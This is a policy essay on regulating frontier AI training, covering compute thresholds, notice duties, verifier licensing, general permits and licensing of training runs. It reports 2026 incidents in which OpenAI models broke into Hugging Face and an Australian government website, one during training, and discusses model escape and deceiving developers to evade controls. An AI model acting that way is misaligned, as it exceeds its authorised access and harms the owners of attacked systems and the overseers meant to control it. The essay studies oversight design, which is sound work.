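If a duty arises only when a run crosses a compute threshold, the authority learns of the run late. In the EU, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or of learning that it will. Suppose the developer intends to sell the model in Europe and reserves its chips 60 days before the run, knowing from its plan that the total will pass 10^25. It must then notify the Commission at least 46 days before training starts. If only the crossing counted, the deadline would fall on day 17 of the run. For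 a threshold of 10^26, it would fall on day 43, when nearly half the run would be over and the developer would have spent $206 million on rent.

The difference between planned and completed compute matters even more for a licence. If a developer needed permission only to go beyond 10^26 FLOP, it could train lawfully for 29 days and would already have a very capable model when it applied. To control the start of a run, a licensing law has to apply to the planned total compute.

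However, a developer that intends to stop at 9 × 10^25 FLOP may carry on because the results are good. In its guidelines, the Commission therefore tells providers below the threshold to keep monitoring their actual and expected compute use, and to notify if the forecast rises above the threshold. It also accepts estimates accurate to within 30%. A provider that honestly reported 8 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore be heading for 1.04 × 10^25, so a rule based on plans still needs a backstop that applies when a developer actually crosses the threshold.

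SB 53 covers a developer that has begun training and intends to use more than 10^26 operations, so the developer in the example would be covered from the first day. The FRONTIER Act is less clear because, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, it covers anyone who has "initiated the training of" a frontier model but defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. On the tenth day, the developer could argue that it has not yet begun to train any such model, because none will exist until day 29. Trahan's rewrite could remove the ambiguity by copying SB 53's wording on intent.

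### How well computation predicts danger

The evidence that computation matters comes from scaling laws. When developers increase parameters, data and computation together, a model's errors in predicting text fall smoothly and predictably. Its practical abilities generally improve too, but less evenly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* reports that early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on arithmetic until performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Critics reply that such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring and that a finer measure would show steady progress. A finer measure may not help a regulator much, since an attempt to break into a computer also either succeeds or fails. An official can infer from the figure of 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP that the example model should predict text better than a smaller one, but not which systems it will be able to break into.

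The computation needed for a given ability also falls over time. The same article cites research that found algorithms improved enough to have the same effect as doubling training computation every nine months. If that rate held for three years, a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 FLOP by using about 6 × 10^24, which is below even the European threshold.

A threshold based only on computation and set at 10^25 FLOP would have missed R1, one of the most capable models of its time, which the Chinese developer DeepSeek released in January 2025. R1 came close to OpenAI's o1 on tests of mathematics and programming. According to DeepSeek, the model underneath R1 uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual approximation puts that training at 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and the reinforcement learning that followed was much too small to bring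 the total to 10^25.

Reinforcement learning makes training computation harder to count. Estimates used to include only the final run on text, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds* reports that later enhancements can improve a model as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in that run's computation. The EU and California count later training, as the FRONTIER Act would. But during reinforcement learning a model makes many attempts at a task, and a developer might describe some of them as evaluations, which the European Commission does not count. The Commission's guidelines require a provider that generates 100 private samples of training text and keeps the best 10 to count the computation for all 100. By the same reasoning, failed attempts at a training task should count too.

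No training threshold counts the computation a model uses when it answers. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and longer reasoning can produce better answers. At two operations per parameter per token, a million tokens of reasoning would take the example model 2 × 10^18 FLOP, none of which appears in its training total. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argued that a shift toward this kind of computation would make laws based on training scale outdated and let more companies reach the frontier. He relied partly on press reports that the largest new training runs had disappointed their developers, and acknowledged that others disagreed. But his legal argument requires only that developers can improve a model's results by letting it reason for longer, even if training on text has not reached a limit.

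Distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the output of a stronger one, leaves an even larger gap. Suppose a second company has the example model write two trillion tokens of text and trains a new model with 100 billion parameters on them. Writing the text takes 4 × 10^24 FLOP and training the new model takes 1.2 × 10^24. If the text is private, the guidelines require the company to count both, but not the 3.1 × 10^26 that went into training the original model. Its total is 5.2 × 10^24, about half the European threshold. That total doesn't depend on how much of the original's ability the new model would acquire, which is uncertain.

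Specialised models can be dangerous at much smaller scales. Researchers who reversed the purpose of MegaSyn, a drug-discovery program, obtained tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules in under six hours. President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set a separate reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Such a threshold needs a definition of "mainly", and a developer could avoid it by adding other data.

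Most of these problems cause a threshold to miss dangerous models, and lowering it far enough to catch them all would also cover hundreds of harmless ones. It is better to let officials designate individual models, because they can then act when tests reveal dangers that the FLOP figure did not indicate. But officials still need a threshold before training, and the planned amount of computation is still the most useful single measure for deciding whose plans they should see in advance.

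### Regulating the company instead of the model

Supporters of entity-based regulation would avoid much of this arithmetic by choosing which companies to cover and applying the law to all their frontier work. A company that spends billions of dollars on AI research would have duties whether it put the money into training on text, reinforcement learning or distillation, and nobody would have to decide when an updated model counts as a new one.

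The approach also fits risks that are not specific to one model. Weak security exposes every set of weights a company holds. Staff may use several unreleased models together, and the techniques they discover can be as valuable to a thief as the weights. A company can prepare for these duties because it can tell from its accounts that it will be covered next month. Under model-by-model rules, coverage may depend on a late change to a training plan.

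DeepSeek also poses a problem for this approach, since a company can build a strong model without the budget of the largest American laboratories. A spending test would also miss a small group that had stolen a model's weights. Nor does it identify the activity that needs permission, so if the law required a licence to train, officials would still have to decide whether the licence covered only the example run or everything the company did with its chips. Company-wide coverage therefore works well for continuing duties such as security and incident reporting, but a licence for a particular run also needs a measure of the run itself.

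The FRONTIER Act is only partly entity-based. Its financial tests apply only to companies that already count as frontier developers, so a company that spent $20 billion on AI but kept every model below 10^26 operations would fall outside all three tiers. The bill would protect small developers from the heavier duties, as entity-based regulation is meant to do, but it would still have the weaknesses of a compute threshold.

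### Who may move a threshold, and in which direction

The European Commission can raise or lower the 10^25 threshold by a delegated act, a regulation that amends details of a law without a new legislative procedure. Either the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, can block the act. Most of the pressure has been to raise the threshold. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted to ease the burden on their own companies. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who has often warned of AI's dangers, was among the experts who supported a revision.

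Part of the reason is that more and more models pass the threshold. By June 2025, the research organisation Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models that it believed were above 10^25, and it estimated that xAI's Grok 3 was above 10^26. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models were expected to pass 10^25 in the coming months. These counts are estimates because developers rarely publish their training compute. The Commission made a review of the threshold one of its priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), but in April it had still not committed to a change.

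In California, only the legislature can change the 10^26-operation threshold. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions and recommend changes every year, starting by January 2027.

The FRONTIER Act as introduced would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise the computation, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them. The Under Secretary would have to review the thresholds at least every two years, and an increase could take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication. A good reason for barring reductions is that an official could otherwise extend the law to companies that Congress had chosen to leave out.

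But the bill also tells the Under Secretary to consider advances in algorithms, which are mostly a reason to lower the computation threshold. If efficiency doubled every nine months, then by the end of the first two years a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations using only about 1.6 × 10^25, and fall outside the Act. The Under Secretary would have to ask Congress for an amendment to lower the threshold. Some researchers have proposed measuring "effective compute", which would adjust the figure for better algorithms much as a price index adjusts for inflation, but they have not agreed on how to calculate it. It would be simpler to let the Under Secretary lower the threshold as well as raise it, down to a minimum set by Congress.

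## Routine operation under notice, registration and general permits

The lightest duty a law can impose on a developer is to notify an authority of any training run above a threshold. Legislatures often also require the developer to register, publish a safety plan, report serious incidents or pay an outsider to check its work. None of these duties requires the developer to wait for an official's consent. They differ in how much the authority knows when training starts, which is often very little.

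### What developers owe before training starts

The EU comes closest to requiring advance notice of a run. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider has at most two weeks to notify the Commission, and that period can begin as soon as the provider learns that its model will meet the threshold. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* explains that the period is counted from when the provider knows because developers plan large runs well ahead and allocate the computing power in advance. If the developer in the example booked its chips a week before training instead of 60 days before, it could start training and notify the Commission up to a week later.

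The notice must include an estimate of the computation and explain how the provider calculated it, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025). The provider may train the model even if the Commission rejects its request for an exemption. For a model that later reaches the European market, the guidelines apply the Act's duties from the start of pre-training, the long first stage of training on text.

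A study in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, published by the Commission's research service, proposes that notice should fall due when a developer commits resources to pre-training. That would settle arguments about when the developer "knew", because commitments such as chip contracts are dated. The study's suggestions for detecting undeclared runs include monitoring large computing clusters, protecting whistleblowers, and comparing a compute estimate based on hardware with one based on parameters and training data. A discrepancy between the two estimates would give an inspector a reason to ask for the logs.

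California's SB 53 does not require developers to notify the state of individual training runs. A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework for its frontier models (Counsel Stack, *California § 22757.12*, 2025). A new developer with enough revenue to count as large needs a framework from the first day of its first run. Large developers must also publish a report on each new model by the day they deploy it. Every three months, or on another agreed schedule, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The state might therefore not learn of the example run until it had ended.

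Tam notes in *United States* that New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The act follows California's model but shortens the deadline for reporting a serious incident from 15 days to 72 hours. Large developers must also register with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, but they don't have to register individual training runs or ask for consent.

Illinois has enacted SB 315, which requires annual independent compliance audits starting in 2028. An annual audit does not delay the start of training either. The example run lasts 90 days, so it could finish nine months before the auditor arrives.

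The FRONTIER Act, still a bill, has the stricter wording of a ban, but in effect it requires a notification about the company. As introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, it provides that a large frontier developer "may not develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid a fee. The bill gives the Under Secretary no power to refuse a complete statement, so the developer need not wait for an answer. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, but not chips, FLOP or start dates.

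Even that notification could come late, because a developer has 90 days to file after it first qualifies as large. If a company had already spent $1 billion on AI, had the necessary revenue, and first qualified by starting the example run, its statement would be due as the run ended. The penalty for failing to file is $10,000 a day, about what the developer pays to rent chips for three minutes.

### Licensing the verifiers and leaving developers unlicensed

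The FRONTIER Act's licensing requirement would apply only to certain organisations that examine developers. Large developers would hire an auditor every year to check whether they had followed their own safety frameworks. The auditor would need relevant expertise and could have no financial interest in the developer, but would not need a licence. Very large developers would also hire an independent verification organisation, licensed by the Under Secretary, to judge whether their frameworks were good enough.

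The verifier assesses whether the developer's precautions ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines that risk as a foreseeable and material chance that a single incident will, in one of several listed ways, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. An applicant for a verifier's licence must submit its proposed tests, methods and staff qualifications. Before granting the licence, the Under Secretary must find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that its plan is adequate.

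The Under Secretary must revoke a verifier's licence if models it approved turn out to lack adequate precautions. The verifier keeps its licence if it had reported the weakness and recommended a sufficient remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This gives verifiers a strong reason to write problems down, which matters more because the bill protects them from almost all lawsuits over catastrophic harm. A victim could sue only over death or serious physical injury, and would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence.

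The verifier must report at least every six months to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time. The developer has 14 days to tell the verifier what it will do about any recommendations, and the verifier has another seven to say whether that is enough. A 90-day training run could begin and end between two regular reports. The bill partly closes that gap by requiring a supplementary report within seven days if the verifier concludes that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds. The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment at any time.

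The advantage of this design is that developers can keep training while the government examines a few verifiers' methods. But the duty to hire a verifier applies only once one is available. If the Under Secretary took the full 180 days to write the rules and then licensed the first verifier immediately, existing developers would have until about 18 months after enactment to hire one. The first regular report could come six months after that.

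Anthropic has pitched a draft bill to lawmakers, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The bill would have evaluators register with the Commerce Department instead of obtaining licences. Two California bills introduced in 2025, SB 813 and AB 1405, take other approaches to regulating evaluators. Neither had become law by the end of 2025, and their legislative session closed on 30 November 2026.

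| Proposal | What the government does about examiners | What developers would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Licenses verifiers after judging their methods and independence | Very large developers must hire one |
| Anthropic's draft | Registers evaluators | Have frontier models independently evaluated |
| SB 813, as introduced | Designates private certifiers after reviewing their plans | Nothing, but certification would give them a defence in some injury lawsuits |
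| AB 1405, as introduced | Enrols AI auditors, lists them and takes complaints about them | Nothing new |

Under SB 813, developers seeking protection from lawsuits would have had a reason to choose the most lenient certifier, and certifiers would have had a reason to be lenient to attract customers. The threat of losing their state designation would have had to outweigh these incentives. AB 1405 avoided that problem because enrolment gave developers no legal protection, but enrolment also gave the public little information about an auditor's competence. If an audit carries legal weight, the government should judge the auditor's competence first, as it would under the FRONTIER Act.

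### Whether the paperwork makes anyone safer

Critics say developers can satisfy these duties by producing documents, without changing how they train. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology says outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). A paper she co-wrote also warns that the companies could capture the system meant to check them.

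The FRONTIER Act is open to this criticism. Its penalties apply if a very large developer refuses a verifier access or fails to answer a report. The July text does not directly penalise a developer for rejecting the verifier's advice, although the Under Secretary's rules must set out when corrective action is mandatory. The reports' effect would depend heavily on those rules.

The events of 2026 also support the critics. SB 53 was in force when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and the Australian government website, but it prevented neither intrusion. It might not have required a report either, because the law counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. An intrusion that hurt nobody would have to qualify on other grounds, such as the model deceiving its developer to get around its controls.

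The FRONTIER Act drops the injury requirement and gives developers 72 hours to report. But the bill is unclear about models still in training, so the developer in the example might not have to report an escape on the tenth day. Trahan's rewrite would widen incident reporting and add audits of recursive self-improvement, according to a Politico story summarised by Lau and colleagues. Clarifying how the bill treats models still in training would help more than these changes in an incident like the Australian one.

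Supporters can reply that SB 53 makes a company's safety promises enforceable. If a framework commits the developer to keeping models off the open internet during training, the state can sue when an engineer connects one. Enforcement works only if the promise is specific, and SB 53 lets the company choose the wording. The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation would pay for five hours of chip rental in the example, so the fine alone is unlikely to change a developer's plans.

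There is little direct evidence about compliance, since the California duties are eleven months old and the first Illinois audits are more than a year away. The Commission recently asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had, which suggests that it does not consider existing reports sufficient. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues that oversight begins too late without truly independent verification and records made at the time of the events. For a training run, that means logs that the software writes as it works, which are much harder to tidy up than an account that staff put together for an auditor months later.

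### Notice for low-risk biology and consent for the rest

EU law on genetically modified microorganisms combines notification and licensing. Directive 2009/41/EC covers "contained use", meaning work behind barriers that limit the organisms' contact with people and the environment. The user assesses the risk and assigns the work to one of four classes.

| Class | Risk | What must happen before work begins |
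|---|---|---|
| 1 | None or negligible | The user notifies the authority before first using the premises; later class 1 projects need only a written risk assessment kept on file |
| 2 | Low | The user notifies each project and waits 45 days if the premises are new to this class, unless the authority objects or agrees to an earlier start |
| 3 and 4 | Moderate and high | The authority must consent in writing, within 45 days if it has already cleared the premises for such work and within 90 days otherwise |

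Much of the checking concerns the laboratory, so once the authority has cleared the premises for class 2 work, the user can begin the next class 2 project there as soon as it has notified the authority. AI law could treat data centres the same way, since their security and isolation change less between training runs than the models do. A laboratory user unsure which class applies must take the stricter precautions unless the authority accepts evidence that weaker ones are enough.

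Unlike a biologist, who usually knows which organism and genes a project will use, a developer does not know what its model will be able to do. The class of a training run would have to be based on the planned computation and on tests of earlier models, and the developer would need to revise it as training produced new checkpoints.

### A general permit for AI training

A workable general permit for large training runs might require the developer to:

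- notify the authority once of each data centre it uses, and name someone there who can stop a run at any hour
- give models no route to the open internet during training, apart from connections that it lists and monitors
- encrypt the weights and log everyone who gets access to them
- test checkpoints at fixed intervals and keep the results
- report any escape or theft within 72 hours, whether or not it hurt anyone
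- keep the training software's own logs for five years

At the example's rate of computation, a run of 10^24 FLOP would take about 694,000 chip-hours, or 29 days on 1,000 chips, and cost about $1.4 million. If the authority had already been notified of the data centre, the developer could begin the same day and keep the records on file. Compulsory verification would be hard to justify for a run of this size, because an auditor charging $300,000 would add more than a fifth to the cost, compared with less than a tenth of one per cent for the example run.

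For the example run, the permit should also require 45 days' notice, with evidence on each condition, and an independent verifier with access to the checkpoints. The developer could avoid paying for idle chips by giving notice before its chip rental began. During the 45 days, the authority could stop the run only by showing that the developer did not meet a condition.

The permit also needs a rule for small failures, such as a single open connection, because engineers would otherwise have good reason to hide them. The developer could keep its permission if it reported the connection and closed it within a day, and if the model had not used it.

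Published conditions work well for isolation and security, because officials can describe a secure data centre before anyone applies, but much less well for dangerous abilities that no earlier model has had. The permit should therefore set thresholds for test results above which a developer must apply for an individual decision instead of relying on the permit. A developer should also have to apply for one if it wants a model to browse the open internet freely during reinforcement learning.

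### China's filing system

China's Interim Measures require providers of certain public AI services to make a filing called *bei'an*. The word suggests a notification, as do the older rules on recommendation algorithms that supply its procedure. Under those rules, a provider files within ten working days *after* its service starts. The authority then has 30 working days to record the filing if the documents are complete.

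Officials apply the system differently to generative AI. Providers submit their materials to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, which passes them to the national office. Providers wait for acceptance before opening the service to the public. Under a 2024 technical standard, they should draw at least 1,000 questions from a test bank and obtain acceptable answers to at least 90%. Most of the test concerns prohibited content, including political content. The administration had accepted 346 services by the end of March 2025. Applications that only call a model that has already completed the process can use a simpler local registration.

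A provider that must prove its service acceptable and wait for approval is applying for a licence to launch, even if the procedure is called a filing. Under China's Administrative Licensing Law, ministries cannot create licences through their own rules, and the Interim Measures are ministerial rules. Calling the procedure a filing avoids that restriction, but it may also leave a provider that never hears back with less protection than a refused licence applicant, who is entitled to reasons and can appeal.

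The system does not license training. A Chinese developer carrying out the example run would face a wait only when it wanted to offer the model to the public.

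## Approval required before a training run begins

China requires approval when a service launches, but a few American proposals would require developers to get it before they start training. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) examined what federal agencies could do with their current powers and found that Congress would almost certainly have to pass a new statute for this. The statute would have to define what needs a licence and what happens if the authority doesn't answer an application.

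### What a licence can attach to

A licence can attach to the developer, the single training run, the data centre or the finished model.

A developer's licence works like a bank's. The authority examines the company's security, staff and safety procedures once, and the licensed company can then begin training runs whenever it likes. This would keep a careless company from training at all, but it would not stop a well-run company from giving its next model free access to the internet unless the licence prohibited that.

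If each licence covers a single run, the authority sees the plan for that model, including its tools and data. The statute must define where one run ends. Suppose the developer in the example saves a checkpoint on day 60 and trains three different models from it. The developer could call this one run or several, and would probably choose whichever required fewer applications.

A data-centre licence binds the compute provider. It could require the provider to verify an unknown company's identity before renting it 100,000 chips. But a data centre that passes every inspection can still host a dangerous training run, because the chips do the same arithmetic whether the run is dangerous or harmless.

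When the licence attaches to the finished model, officials can test the model itself, but only after the example run is over. That is too late if the model escaped on day 10 or a thief copied the weights on day 60. A licence that covers only release would also let the developer use the model internally indefinitely.

### ControlAI's three licences

The campaign group ControlAI wants governments to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people at most tasks. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes turning the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, into an independent agency with a commission drawn from both parties. Fees from AI companies could pay for it. The agency would issue three kinds of licence:

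- a training licence for developers that want to train above 10^25 FLOP, who must submit plans for reducing risks and shutting systems down
- a compute licence for cloud providers and data centres that operate above 10^17 FLOP per second, who must track their hardware and verify their customers' identities
- an application licence for companies that build products on a licensed model, who must declare the purpose and the sector

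The developer in the example would need the first, and its compute provider would need the second. At the example's rental rates, the smallest run that needs a training licence would cost about $14 million, so the requirement would apply to far more than the largest companies.

The compute licence would apply even more widely. Its threshold of 10^17 FLOP per second is the peak speed of only 100 of the example's chips, which would need more than three years to reach 10^25 FLOP. Such a low threshold makes it harder to split a large run among small sites, but it would also impose identity checks on many data centres that could never host a covered run alone. A threshold of 10^18 FLOP per second would still cover every site that could finish a 10^25 FLOP run within about four months.

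Applications that closely resemble licensed ones, with no significant gain in capability, would receive automatic approval. Their developers would almost have a general permit, although someone would still have to decide what counts as a close resemblance. ControlAI does not propose automatic approval for training. It also proposes no deadline for the agency's decision, so a developer could not safely reserve chips for a training run.

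The proposal would also ban AI systems of any size from surpassing human intelligence in general tasks, or from improving or developing other AI systems. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a version for governments generally, adds that the regulator could withdraw licences, delete systems and pursue offenders criminally. Read literally, the ban on AI improving AI would prohibit the developer in the example from letting an older model write the training software or grade the new model's answers. The ban would need a narrower definition for the training licence to be of much use.

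### The Center for AI Policy's model bill of 2024

An earlier model bill, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, set out the licensing procedure in more detail. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, announced it in *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The center argued that private companies lack sufficient incentives to deal with the risk themselves. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz went through the bill section by section in *RTFB*. Congress never enacted it.

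| Tier | Initial definition | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Low concern | Under 10^24 FLOP in the final training run | None |
| Medium concern | At least 10^24 FLOP, without meeting the test for a higher tier | Register the training plan, test the model monthly, and stop training if it scores 80% on any of certain benchmarks |
| High concern | An ability that could pose a major security risk, or abilities at or very near the frontier | Obtain permits |
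| Extremely high concern | For the new agency to define within 12 months | Meet stricter deployment standards, due within 30 months |

The bill would have classed the example run as high-concern because its model would be near the frontier. It would have required separate permits for the hardware, the training, the possession of weights and the deployment. The developer would have needed the first three before or very soon after starting, since it possesses weights as soon as it saves a checkpoint. A randomly selected panel of three officials would have had to decide each application within 60 days, though the bill allowed that the agency might lack the capacity to do so. The company could have appealed the decision to a board and then to the courts.

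For a training permit, the panel would consider the model's maximum intended abilities, the developer's theory of how those abilities would develop, its plan for halting if the results departed from that theory, the computing budget, and the protection against escape. It would score applications, partly on the company's reputation, instead of checking them against fixed requirements. Mowshowitz supported most of the bill's aims but objected to this because an applicant could follow all the rules and still be refused. He wanted more of the criteria to be hard requirements.

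The bill let developers of narrow systems, such as weather forecasting and self-driving cars, use a fast-track form of less than two pages. Mowshowitz doubted that a system's stated purpose was the right test, since what matters is what the underlying model can do. He also noticed that the penalties gave a developer that expected a refusal a reason not to apply. Training after a refusal was a felony, with 10 to 25 years in prison, while improving a frontier model without ever applying was a misdemeanour, with six months to a year.

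The emergency powers drew some of the sharpest criticism. The President could declare an AI emergency for up to a year, and only Congress could prolong it. During the emergency, the government could suspend permits, seize weights, restrict access to hardware or impose a general moratorium. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute called the bill the most authoritarian technology legislation he had ever read. In a *Letter to the editor of Reason magazine*, Green-Lowe, the center's director, replied that Chilson had exaggerated how long the powers would last, and that they would lapse after two months without the President's approval. Mowshowitz defended the principle by asking what critics wanted a President to do about a system that posed an imminent threat, other than order it shut down.

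A year later, the group moved its proposed permit requirement to the deployment stage. The Center for AI Policy (2025) announced a successor bill in which independent auditors would examine frontier systems before a federal office issued deployment permits. The bill exempted developers that spent less than $1 billion on training, so a developer whose only run was the $432 million example would not have needed a permit.

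### Two pending bills that control release

U.S. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in September 2025. The bill would require developers of systems trained with more than 10^26 operations to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme and to hand over code, training data and weights on request. A developer that did not comply could not deploy its system. The bill defines deployment as giving anyone access to the system outside the developer's custody.

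The bill's definition of a developer includes a company that takes steps to start a training run, so the department could try to demand information on the first day of the example run. But the bill has the same problem as the FRONTIER Act, in that it covers only a system that "was trained" above the threshold. The department could not refuse permission to train, and because the bill sets no pass mark, it could not clearly refuse permission to release either. A developer that took part in the tests and supplied what the department asked for could still release a model that did badly. The programme is therefore compulsory testing rather than a licence, though a slow department might delay a release in practice, since the bill sets no deadline for the tests.

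The bill sets a minimum fine of $1 million a day for a violation, about a fifth of the example's daily rent, and no maximum. The Secretary of Energy would also have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days. The plan would include recommendations on licensing, so the bill could lead to a licensing law later.

The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee the day it was introduced, and in June 2026 the tracking site Legisletter still listed that referral as the latest action (*S. 2938*). In September the sponsors cited the break-ins by AI agents when they asked congressional leaders for a vote (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act before the election, and President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax.

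The American AI Security Act comes closer to a licence. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on 10 November 2026 and that it is before two House committees. A developer would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic intelligence service, access to a covered model before first releasing it or deploying it after a substantial modification. The NSA would check whether the model could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days for the review and, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*, could extend it only once, by another 30.

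Under the bill, a developer could generally deploy a model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead, which amounts to deemed approval of a release licence. The bill would not require approval for training, but it would still depart sharply from Trump's executive order of June 2026, which created a voluntary framework and expressly did not authorise mandatory licensing.

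A 2024 bill in the U.S. Congress would have put frontier models, chips and cloud services under a single AI Safety Review Office, but it lapsed with that Congress. Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would pause advanced development until a new regulator has set up a process for reviewing models.

| Proposal | Position in December 2026 | Approval to train? | Approval to release? | Time limit |
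|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Proposal only | Yes, from 10^25 FLOP | Yes, for applications | None proposed |
| Center for AI Policy, 2024 | Never enacted | Yes, for high-concern systems | Yes | 60 days |
| Hawley-Blumenthal | Pending | No | Testing is compulsory, without a pass mark | None |
| American AI Security Act | Pending | No | Yes | 30 days, plus 30, then deployment may go ahead |

### The two defaults of American drug law

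Under American drug law, a company may test a new drug on people if the regulator does not object, but it needs the regulator's approval to sell the drug. Before testing, the company sends the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) its laboratory and animal results and a plan for the study. It may begin 30 days later unless the FDA imposes a clinical hold, an order to delay or stop the study. To get approval to sell the drug, the company must present substantial evidence from controlled studies that the drug works, and it may not start selling until the FDA approves, however long that takes. For a drug with a new active ingredient, the FDA aims to finish a standard review in ten months after a 60-day initial check, or about a year in all.

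The table below applies these rules to the example run. It assumes that the developer files on day 0 and submits any application for release on the day training ends, and that the authority takes all the time it is allowed. For the 2024 model bill, it also assumes that the developer applies at the same time for all the permits it needs before training.

| Rule | Training starts | Training ends | Earliest release |
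|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | Day 0 | Day 90 | Day 90 |
| American AI Security Act | Day 0 | Day 90 | Day 150 |
| FDA's rule for studies, applied to training | Day 30 | Day 120 | Day 120 |
| Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill | Day 60 | Day 150 | Day 210 |
| FDA's rule for sales, applied to training, with a one-year review | Day 365 | Day 455 | Day 455 |

A developer can avoid paying for idle chips during a 30-day wait by filing before its rental begins, but this does not solve the problem for a year-long review, because the regulator may refuse the application. Renting the chips on the filing day and leaving them idle for a year would cost $1.75 billion, four times the price of the run. If algorithmic efficiency kept doubling every nine months, a competitor could match the planned model with about 40% of the computation by the time the developer received its licence.

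Suppose an authority receives six applications a month but can examine only four. Two training runs a month would begin without review under the rule for studies, whereas under the rule for sales the queue would grow by two developers every month. Understaffing could then gradually pause training without a vote by legislators.

Under the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, an application to sell a drug in the United States generally took effect after 60 days unless the FDA acted, a rule known as deemed approval. In 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in other countries. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, kept it off the American market by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, which restarted the clock. In 1962 Congress began requiring the FDA to approve a drug before it could be sold. An AI law with a deadline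 would therefore need to define a complete application and limit how often officials can ask for more information. Otherwise, the deadline may mean little to developers, or the authority to stop a training run may depend on how persistent the reviewing official is.

The FDA's lighter rule for studies is justified because a study exposes a limited number of people, who have agreed to take part and whom doctors monitor. People whose servers a model attacks during training have not agreed to this, so a training run is comparable to a study only if the developer keeps the model isolated. For an isolated run, a reasonable default is to let the developer start after 30 days unless the authority objects. A run in which the model can freely access the open internet exposes the public much as selling a drug does, so the developer should have to wait for explicit approval.

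### The argument for licensing training

The case for a training licence rests on five premises:

1. Training can itself cause grave harm.
2. That harm may be irreversible.
3. An authority can recognise dangerous runs before they begin.
4. Weaker rules are not enough.
5. The gain in safety is worth the delay and the greater concentration of the industry.

The incidents of 2026 support the premise about harm, because an OpenAI model broke into the Australian website while it was still in training. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) lists cyber offence, biological misuse and autonomy among the concerns that newer systems raise, and reports early signs of recursive self-improvement. But the incidents so far have been break-ins, which criminal and civil law already cover, and none was a catastrophe. Supporters of licensing can reply that the same failure would do more damage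 with a more skilful model, and that a law passed after a catastrophe would come too late to prevent it.

That reply is more persuasive for some kinds of training than for others. If the developer in the example spent 75 days on text prediction and the last 15 on reinforcement learning with tools, the danger of a break-in would mostly begin on day 76. Requiring a licence before day 1 would need another justification, such as the risk that someone steals a checkpoint.

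Theft is also the best evidence that harm can be irreversible. Critics point out that training is easier to reverse than almost any other industrial activity, because a developer can stop the chips and delete the model, but deletion works only while the developer has the sole copy. The example model's weights would take about 27 minutes to copy over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. No authority could count on reacting that quickly, so the protection has to be in place beforehand. Either a licence or a binding security standard could provide it.

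### Recognising a dangerous run in advance

The premise that officials can spot dangerous runs is the hardest to defend. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) found that approval regulation, which makes permission depend on experiments, would suit frontier models poorly if legislators simply copied it. Unlike a drug, a model is hard to define as a distinct product, and several organisations may share the work of building and using it. Nobody can assign reliable probabilities to some of the possible harms, and harm may spread beyond the model's users.

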